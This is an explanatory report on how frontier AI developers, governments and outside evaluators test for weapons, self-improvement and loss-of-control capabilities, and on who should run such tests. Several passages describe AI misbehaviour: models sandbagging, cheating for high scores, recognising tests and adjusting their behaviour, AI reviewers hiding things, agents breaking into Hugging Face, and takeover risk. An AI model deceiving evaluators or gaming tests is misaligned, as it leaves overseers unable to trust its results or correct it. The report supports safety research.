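# Evaluation methods for dangerous capabilities in frontier AI: self-improvement, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction

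## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and how its result becomes a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most advanced systems, known as frontier models, run these tests before they release a new model, and some governments and independent organisations run their own. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, which shows buyers how good a model is at programming or mathematics, a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to inform decisions about whether to continue training the model, whether to release it, and what protections to put around it.

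The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, and its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how its member companies work. It lists weapons, cyber-attacks and autonomous AI research as the usual subjects of evaluation, and says some developers also test whether a model could deceive people and undermine their control. Apart from cyber-attacks, these subjects cover three dangers: weapons, self-improvement and loss of control. The three are very different things to measure.

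With chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the danger comes from a person using the model as a tool. Evaluations therefore need to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they would have. This always requires comparing their performance with and without the model. A model that only repeats information found in library books may seem knowledgeable but provide no uplift.

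Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Evaluators want to measure AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which the use of AI speeds up progress in AI research and development. This is a property of a whole company, with its researchers, computers and models working together. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google DeepMind says it expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into people's workflows than from any model alone. When it assesses this danger, it may use evidence about its own rate of progress as well as test scores.

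Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. This can happen without anyone malicious being involved, so testers study the model's own behaviour, both what it can do and what it tends to do when it has the choice (its propensity). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much an argument that this risk is low has to cover. Anthropic makes four claims, and a capability test bears directly on only the first: that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little expected harm, that severe and pervasive misbehaviour it does not know about is very unlikely, and that its defences would probably catch much of what remained.

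### Where the practice came from

The practice took shape in about fourteen months. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card, a document reporting a developer's tests and safety findings, for its model GPT-4. The card reported that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, had tested whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and acquire resources, and had found them ineffective at both. Two months later Toby Shevlane and colleagues, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, separated tests of dangerous capability from tests of whether a model is inclined to use such capability for harm, and argued that both should inform decisions about training, release and security. Anthropic published the first company policy of this sort in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy paired levels of capability with packages of safeguards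 called AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the next package in place in time. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt such a framework in May 2024, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the companies' texts.

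### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The example that follows is invented, but its steps come from published practice.

The company begins with a threat model, a description of who or what would cause harm, by which steps, and where the AI system would matter. Its biosecurity experts picture someone with an undergraduate science degree who can find written instructions but whose laboratory work keeps failing, and who has no experienced colleague to ask why. The AI system might take that colleague's place. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of obstacle a bottleneck. If the experts have picked the wrong bottleneck, the evaluation will measure something irrelevant, however carefully the testers work.

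A capability threshold is a level of ability, specified in advance, at which a developer or law requires stronger safeguards or another response. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

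Testers can't check that directly without making a weapon, so they choose a proxy task, a safe task on which success is thought to indicate ability at the dangerous one. A cheaper option is to ask the model several hundred written questions about why a routine, harmless experiment went wrong, and compare its answers with an expert's. A more expensive one is to bring novices into a teaching laboratory, give half of them the model, and see who completes a harmless procedure. The Frontier Model Forum judges that automated tests run quickly but often give an incomplete picture, while studies with people take longer but produce evidence that applies better outside the test. Our imaginary company starts with the questions.

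An evaluation also has to bring out the model's full ability, through prompting, tools, further training or more computing time. This is called elicitation, and if it is done poorly, the model will seem weaker than it is. Google DeepMind takes trouble over elicitation because other people may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company put into looking for it. It makes an exception for AI research, where it accepts evidence about its own progress because it does not expect outsiders to try much harder than it does. Anthropic (2026) reports, in the published history of its policy, that in 2024 some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or drawing many answers and keeping the best. The company thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

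The other obstacle is that developers train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons. If such a model declines sixty out of a hundred questions about pathogens and the grader marks each refusal as wrong, the low score will reflect the refusal training and show almost nothing about the model's knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises testers to confirm that a low score comes from limited ability rather than from refusals or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model.

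The usual remedy is to test a version of the model with its refusals removed, often called a "helpful-only" model. Users find wordings that get around refusals, and anyone who obtains the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may be able to remove the refusals altogether. Testing without them shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed. The company has to test separately whether the safeguards hold, using the product it plans to release. Google DeepMind organizes its whole procedure around this distinction, assessing "inherent" risk before protections and "residual" risk after them.

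Removing refusals is less suitable for loss-of-control tests because it changes how a model behaves. Testers must observe the released model itself to learn what it tends to do.

Suppose the model answers 80 per cent of the troubleshooting questions correctly. That score means little without human results to compare it with. In this example, experienced biologists average 65 per cent, and science graduates with a search engine average 35. The testers also vary the wording of the questions, repeat the runs and check that the questions were not in the model's training data. If the result holds, the model beats the specialists on the written questions, but the testers still don't know whether it has crossed the threshold.

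### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A tester can rule out a danger by showing that the model fails at a task easier than causing the harm. For example, a model that cannot answer textbook questions about laboratory work will not guide a novice through a long and difficult procedure. A high score on an easy task doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous, because establishing the danger requires showing that the model succeeds at a task very close to the harm.

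A tester can learn much more from a fail than from a pass. Suppose that 20 of 100 models could really guide a novice through the work, and that all 100 take a multiple-choice quiz on laboratory practice. The 20 capable models pass, but so do 64 of the other 80, because the answers were in the books they were trained on. A pass therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20 to about 24 per cent, whereas a fail lowers it to zero, since none of the 16 models that failed is dangerous.

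The quiz could be replaced with a trial in which novices, helped by the model, must complete a harmless procedure of comparable difficulty. A model passes if its novices succeed. In this example, twelve of the twenty dangerous models pass, as do two of the other eighty. Of the fourteen that pass, 86 per cent are dangerous, so a pass is now strong evidence of danger. But eight of the eighty-six that fail are also dangerous, perhaps because the trial was small or the novices used the model badly. Failing a hard test is weaker evidence that a model is safe than failing an easy one.

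This is why a company cannot keep relying on one good test. As models improve, easy tests reach saturation, the point at which models score so high that the test can no longer tell them apart or rule anything out. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough order in which developers move from one kind of assessment to the next. For a model behind the frontier, a developer can often stop at a relative assessment, which argues that the new model is probably safe enough to release because it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model already judged safe enough. That argument doesn't work for the strongest model in the world, so the developer turns to a bottleneck assessment, like the invented one above, and argues that the model still lacks some necessary skill. If the developer can no longer identify a bottleneck, it can run a threat simulation, in which people attempt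 a large part of the whole scenario in harmless form, with and without the model. A simulation does not depend on experts having identified the right bottleneck. If the model makes no difference, the simulation can also support a finding of low risk, provided that enough people took part to detect a real effect.

OpenAI's assessments of its model Astra in 2026 illustrate the difference between the two conclusions, although the danger there was cyber-attack. In August OpenAI announced that test results and expert assessments had led it to conclude that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its policy, meaning that it lacked sufficient evidence that the model fell below that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had gathered more evidence, run further evaluations and come to believe that the model did meet the threshold. This was a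 positive finding that, given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without human direction, even in well-defended systems.

A developer can also remain unsure for a long time whether its models have crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already decided not to rely on those assessments alone, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy required only for models that had crossed the threshold. That seems the right response when a test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability.

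### From score to safeguard

The imaginary company is in the same position. Its model beats the specialists on written troubleshooting, so the company can no longer argue that the bottleneck would still stop a novice. But it has not shown that a real novice would succeed. It can pay for the laboratory trial to find out, or put safeguards in place as a precaution and find out later. Both options are consistent with the Frontier Model Forum's account, and the score does not determine which one to take, so people have to decide.

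At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they decide to go ahead largely on the argument that other developers' models already pose the risk, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers over the company. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Frontier Risk considers the latest version of the framework an improvement overall, but objects that it still relies on internal judgement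 with limited outside accountability.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels that worry it, to flag models that might reach those levels before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company studies how close the danger is and draws up a response. If it decides that the danger is still distant and the risk acceptable, the response may include changing the threshold. This can be reasonable, because every new model will trigger an alert based on a saturated test. But an outsider who sees only that the threshold changed cannot tell whether the company calibrated it well or was too optimistic.

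If the company judges that the model has reached a threshold, it applies safeguards that depend on the danger. To keep novices from obtaining known weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the defences, and security controls. Google DeepMind requires a review of its safeguards against weapons misuse only before a model goes to outside users. For AI research and loss of control, it also requires the review before high-risk use inside the company. This difference makes sense because someone seeking a weapon has to get access from outside, whereas a model can speed up or sabotage research on the developer's own computers.

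Reaching a threshold does not by itself stop a developer from going ahead. Google DeepMind will accept a model that has reached one if it judges the residual risk acceptable, and for misuse that judgement may take into account what other publicly available models can already do. Anthropic no longer makes its original promise to pause. Since February 2026 it has separated the measures it plans to take whatever others do from the more demanding ones it recommends to the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

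### The thresholds the three companies set

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains in general terms that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Google DeepMind also has two tiers. Its Critical Capability Levels concern severe harm, and the Tracked Capability Levels it added in April 2026 concern harm that is significant but less than severe. The table shortens all three companies' wording.

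| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Known types: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Novel types: the model replaces the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. Critical: an expert could create a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could complete the production cycle without people. | Critical: uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale. Tracked: the same actors, significant harm. |
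| Self-improvement | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months. | Acceleration: use of the model has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Automation: it can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. |
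| Loss of control | Systems with wide access, on which people rely heavily, and with enough autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. | No threshold. Autonomous replication, sandbagging and undermining of safeguards are areas of research. | Tracked only: enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. |

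Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the middle column is the most likely to change.

The entries differ in the weapons they cover and the baselines they use. Only Google DeepMind's weapons threshold covers all four types of CBRN weapon. Anthropic's covers chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI says it is still developing threat models and tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI, while Anthropic, for novel weapons, suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. The same model might therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

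None of these thresholds is a test score, and Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed one. The closest to a numerical threshold is its rule on a doubling in the rate of progress. Anthropic's illustration supposes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Because these gains multiply, two normal years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and doubling the rate of progress means achieving that in one year. This differs from doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double progress. Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

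The tense of a threshold's wording affects when it applies. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only after a model "has been used" to speed up progress. Anthropic's applies when the company either observes the doubling or expects it. This allowed Anthropic to determine in November 2026 that it had met the threshold based on models it had not yet built, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026).

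## The main views on who should build the tests and when

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that a threshold it had written itself had been met. People who work on these tests disagree about whether a company should both set and judge its own threshold, and about what should happen while the tests are immature. Some want developers to keep leading the work, while others want it led by governments or by independent organisations with guaranteed access to the models. Others think the poor state of the tests is a reason to slow AI development. Few people hold any of these positions in a pure form.

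### Developers should lead

Developers can start testing before a model is finished, which an outsider who receives it shortly before release cannot do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can track perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, on scientific writing throughout training. This lets them see the model's grasp of a subject improve before it can take an ordinary test. Developers are also the first to know when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer or reasoning at length. The Forum says that such abilities may call for a separate assessment even when the model looks weaker on existing benchmarks.

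The methods also change quickly. The Forum's list of commonly used tests includes LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, whose questions cover knowledge that people planning harm might want. The Forum expects developers to replace such tests once models score near the maximum, and it calls its account a snapshot. If a law had named these benchmarks, companies would have to keep running them even after that point. The Forum holds that any method may be equally valid if it rigorously connects the evidence to a conclusion about safety. This standard leaves developers free to improve their methods but gives a regulator little to enforce.

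Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, opposed official standards for now in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026. He conceded that the public relies mostly on faith in the leading companies to automate AI research safely. But he doubts that officials could design even one good standard, and thinks that trying would probably make safety and security practices worse. He also expects advanced AI to change both what standards can achieve and what people want from them. He therefore considers trusting the companies the best option currently available, and expects technologists to lead when it is time to write standards.

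California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document how they assess catastrophic risk, but let them choose the methods. Ball thinks this freedom may be a strength, because nobody yet knows what the best safeguards are, though critics see it as a weakness. He worries that nobody checks whether the companies follow their own plans. He compares this to Walmart publishing its accounts in a world without auditors, where the public couldn't know whether the figures were true. In reality, private firms check company accounts against principles that a private non-profit body writes under a federal regulator's supervision. He estimates that the fees average less than 0.1 per cent of a public company's revenue. He would like a similar system for AI, in which companies design their own safety practices and private auditors check that they follow them.

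By late November Ball was working at OpenAI, though he stressed that he was writing only for himself. In Hyperdimensional he distinguished two kinds of recursive self-improvement. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make better versions of it, as iron tools once helped smiths make more and better iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball wants laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, so he would not leave strong recursion to the companies. But he sees almost no evidence that it has begun, and he objects to banning weak recursion, which developers also use to monitor their models and improve security. If he is right, a measurement showing only that research has sped up is a poor reason for a ban, since weak recursion alone could be the cause.

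Leaving the tests to developers is a problem because they have a large financial stake in the results. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the staff who assess a model from the staff who build it. This helps reduce unintentional bias, but both groups still work for the same management.

### Governments should build the tests

Government testing is easiest to justify for weapons. An evaluator has to know whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is right, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. A company without access to it has to avoid the hardest questions or ask some whose answers it cannot fully check. Governments, unlike a company's safety team, also have to answer to the public for wrong decisions.

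In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Department of Commerce, is responsible for this work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it in mid-2026 as having some of the strongest technical staff in Washington but very little influence. No one in the federal government or the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. CAISI was only marginally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls, and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the company took it offline, but the result apparently had little effect.

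CAISI is also small, with a budget of about $15 million this year. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer notes that the companies' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, wants CAISI to be able to do what AISI does, given that the leading developers are American. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would authorise $100 million for CAISI, roughly the British level. Another bill would raise its funding only to $20 million but would write its duties into law, making it harder for a hostile administration to dismantle.

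Even with more funding, CAISI's place in the Department of Commerce could be a problem, because the department exists mainly to promote economic growth, which can conflict with holding back a dangerous product. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have therefore discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, or to the Departments of War or State. The Department of Energy looks like the natural choice for weapons tests, since it is responsible for the American nuclear arsenal.

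Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, want the government to be able to understand automated AI research before it has to act on it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they argue that much of the best information about this research remains inside the companies, and that the research could accelerate progress with little warning. If slowing down became necessary, they would have the government specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They say this will be impossible without preparation now.

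Fist and colleagues are less confident in government than this plan might suggest. They are unsure whether deliberately slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because the government might regulate badly. So they recommend only measures that meet five conditions. A measure should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create an apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. Better government testing meets these conditions fairly easily, because an office that learns to assess models is useful even if AI research never accelerates as feared.

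CAISI's recent history gives some support to people who distrust official testing. In April 2026 the White House removed the office's newly chosen head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer says observers attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of his former employer, Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models, which voters need to see to hold the government to account for its tests.

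### Independent evaluators should design and judge

A third-party evaluator is an organisation, other than the developer or the state, that tests models or reviews a developer's evidence. The basic argument for using them is that developers should not mark their own work. Developers now make this argument too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not other companies followed.

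These embedded evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models pursue the goals the company intends. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also calls embedding them the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, since outsiders cannot easily see how fast a company's research is moving.

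Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit, had already tried a version of this. In a video recorded in May 2026, Wiblin says that a specialist in finding weaknesses spent three weeks inside Anthropic, with instructions to imagine being an evil version of the company's model, Claude. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model cannot look for gaps in a company's internal defences this way.

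Such access currently depends on the company's goodwill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that companies can almost dictate terms to their evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. By November Amodei was also asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier.

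In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the science is not yet mature enough for this kind of auditing. An auditor needs a precise claim to check, and companies' claims about loss of control are too general to verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should first produce much more evidence. They would form hypotheses about how control might fail, look for many ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Shared technical standards, enforced across the industry, would come later. Cotra writes in a personal capacity but describes METR's investigations as her own work.

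Her argument weakens Ball's comparison with accounting. Walmart's auditors can check its books because accountants already agree on how to count revenue. No comparable agreement exists on how to measure whether a model might undermine human control, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its plan without learning whether the plan was any good.

Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence. Companies could copy one another's methods, which is difficult now because the law and rivalry discourage private exchanges and published reports leave out practical detail. Scientists outside the companies, who would suffer in a catastrophe but gain much less than the companies from moving fast, could join the discussion about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She admits that the openness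 will never be complete. METR explained its methods when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but did not publish its prompts or code.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should guarantee access and receive the results. Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress happening in months or less. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, while copies of an AI system that could replace them might do the work of millions.

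The paper calls for auditors inside the leading companies and for mandatory reporting to governments. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, lists the indicators as how much research AI has automated, how fast capability is rising, where research money goes, and how far companies use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Chan and colleagues also want limits on how fast capabilities grow and monitoring of high-stakes experiments, with the power to stop them. They acknowledge that shortages of hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns might prevent an intelligence explosion, but they want the arrangements in place before one starts. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports their warning that it may be too late afterwards.

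Independent evaluators appeal partly because an office the size of CAISI cannot put people inside every leading company. But evaluators are scarce too. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Companies may also give evaluators less access than promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI but thinks neither has given evaluators the full access of an employee, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. He also asks what happens when a test goes badly, since testing and auditing have no force unless somebody has to act on the result.

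### Restraint should not wait for tests

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 in 2023, and was head of safety at the US government's testing office from 2024 to 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee. In November 2026, speaking only for himself, he gave three lectures in Toronto, which he and Wiblin have published. In them he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would run the world as people do now and nobody could stop them.

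In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He also put the chance that developers will build superintelligence within a year at about one in three if they do not slow down. He conceded that these figures are subjective, because there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to base them on. The case for restraint depends on the risk being large and near, but not on its exact size.

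Christiano objects to relying on tests because of how developers train models. They reward high scores, and he argues that this produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A model can also look for what the examiner wants in a safety evaluation. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports him saying that models can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. He also expects people to lose the ability to follow much of AI development themselves. They would then need AI systems to review other AI systems, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, and the reviewers might hide things too.

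Christiano argues for slowing down now, before the evidence is conclusive, because developers may not be able to slow down later. AI might go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. To stop partway, a company would have to notice that something was going wrong, and he doubts that risk assessment is mature enough for that. It would also have to protect the model and the methods for building it from theft. If a rival country stole them, the rival would continue even if the company stopped, so the company might carry on with work it believed to be dangerous. He therefore wants development to slow until companies and governments have the security, governance and risk management to slow it again when they need to.

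He told his audience that slowing down would mean not training bigger and smarter models for the time being. He does not propose giving up AI. He is most definite about companies' work on algorithms that get more ability from the same computing power, which he says they should stop "right now" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

This amounts to a claim about the burden of proof. Sometimes a test can neither rule out a danger nor establish it, as happened with OpenAI's Astra in August 2026. The developer must then wait if it has to show that going ahead is safe, but can continue if critics have to show that doing so is dangerous. Some state lawmakers explicitly put the burden on developers. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies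 to agree on a common pace until progress on safety had "demonstrably" overtaken the race for capability.

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a milder statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. Fortune (2026) describes it as asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories argue that the companies may be close to automating AI research and that nobody can predict how much this will speed up progress. Reece (2026) quotes their view that society "may need the option to buy time". They want government support because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains, any company that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage.

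The statement falls well short of Christiano's position. Someone who expects that AI development will need to slow down one day can sign it without wanting a slowdown now. Amodei has moved some way towards Christiano. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He now thinks another year or two of studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk. But he still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

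Some test results are also more reassuring than Christiano's account. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. This evidence is about current models, though, and Christiano worries mainly about those that might follow within a year.

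Slowing down also requires measurement, both to check that companies have really stopped the research they promised to stop and to decide when they may resume. The case for slowing down before the tests are ready is therefore also a case for using the time gained to build better ones.

### Where the views overlap

Ball, Cotra and Christiano all think current methods are immature. Ball concludes that governments should not yet write standards, Cotra that outsiders should produce much more evidence, and Christiano that development should slow. They differ mainly in which mistake they fear most. Ball worries about clumsy rules that would block useful research and be hard to undo. Cotra worries that companies and auditors will settle on judgements that nobody else can examine. Christiano worries that the danger will be discovered too late to stop.

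Letting outside evaluators into the companies has broader agreement. Ball supports embedding third-party evaluators in the largest companies' development teams, which is almost exactly what Amodei proposes. In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the executives of six companies pledged to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The draft House bill that would expand CAISI would also have it license private auditors, so the government would decide who may audit the companies but would not do all the auditing itself. None of this settles who writes the tests, because an evaluator embedded at Anthropic might still spend their time checking Anthropic's own methods.

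Many people also belong to more than one camp. Pachocki and Clark work for developers, signed the July statement, and put their names to a paper asking governments for the power to halt experiments. The researchers at the Institute for Progress support restraint conditionally. They would let AI research continue until it crossed a threshold and then redirect it, which requires being able to measure automated research before it gets out of control.

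### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement depends on facts, such as whether tests for weapons capabilities measure real danger. If a model's answers to written questions reliably predict what a novice could do in a laboratory, developers can do most of the testing themselves. The case for governments doing it is much stronger if evaluators need secret knowledge or large trials with people to find out what a novice could do.

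Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much research they have automated, and Fist and colleagues want thresholds. Both proposals need an indicator that reveals self-improvement early enough to respond, and it is unclear whether anyone can provide one. To capture Ball's distinction, the indicator would also have to show whether AI is helping people do research or has started to direct it.

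A more basic doubt is whether anyone can test for loss of control at all. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a more powerful system would try to undermine human control. Putting evaluators inside the companies makes sense if good methods can be developed soon. If those methods are years away, evaluators can describe what current models do, but they cannot provide the assurance needed to decide whether to build much stronger ones.

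Even a well-designed test is of little use if the model detects it and behaves differently as a result. Having a government or an independent organisation take over testing from the developer does not solve this problem, since the model may detect their tests too. The case for restraint grows stronger as the problem becomes more serious.

It is also unclear whether the result of a test depends on who designs it. A company has an obvious reason to prefer a reassuring result, but that doesn't show that outsiders who examine the same model reach a different one. Independent testing might correct the companies' conclusions, or it might mainly give the public a reason to believe them. Either would be valuable, but only corrections would show that developers' own tests are misleading.

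The last question is how early the tests must exist. If waiting would at worst delay a model's release by a few months, a company can build the test after the model is finished. If a model used only inside the company can speed up research or escape control, the test has to be ready before that use begins. And if Christiano is right that AI could become superhuman within a few months, a test that takes a year to build must be started before anyone can be sure it is needed.

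## Testing a model's knowledge and skill in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters

Without recruiting participants to use a model, a developer can learn a good deal about whether it could help someone make a weapon. The cheapest method is multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark in minutes. Troubleshooting questions, long written answers, sessions with weapons experts and tasks using biological design software cost more, but are closer to what a weapon-maker would need. Most of the public tests concern biology, and the best models now outscore specialists on several of them.

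### Questions with fixed answers

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP, 2024) tests knowledge that someone would need before attempting to make a weapon, or closely related knowledge. Its writers left out questions they thought too sensitive to publish. The chemistry part has 408 questions with four options each. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 58.6 to 78.2 per cent for thirteen open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

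Reflection AI counts whichever letter from A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The model can't reason in writing first, so the scores may understate what it knows. They may also overstate it, since the questions are public and could have been in the training data. A good score shows that a model knows some relevant chemistry, but not that it could plan laboratory work or notice when that work was going wrong.

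SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built its Virology Capabilities Test (2025) around practical problems of that sort. Virology experts wrote the questions, which cover laboratory methods and failed experiments but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, of which 172 require the model to read an image. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others.

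This rule makes the test much harder than ordinary multiple choice. There are 32 ways to mark five statements true or false, and 1,024 ways to mark ten, so random guesses are rarely right. A model that had a 90 per cent chance of judging each statement correctly, with independent errors, would get about 59 per cent of five-statement questions right and 35 per cent of ten-statement ones. Human experts scored 21.1 per cent on the questions without images.

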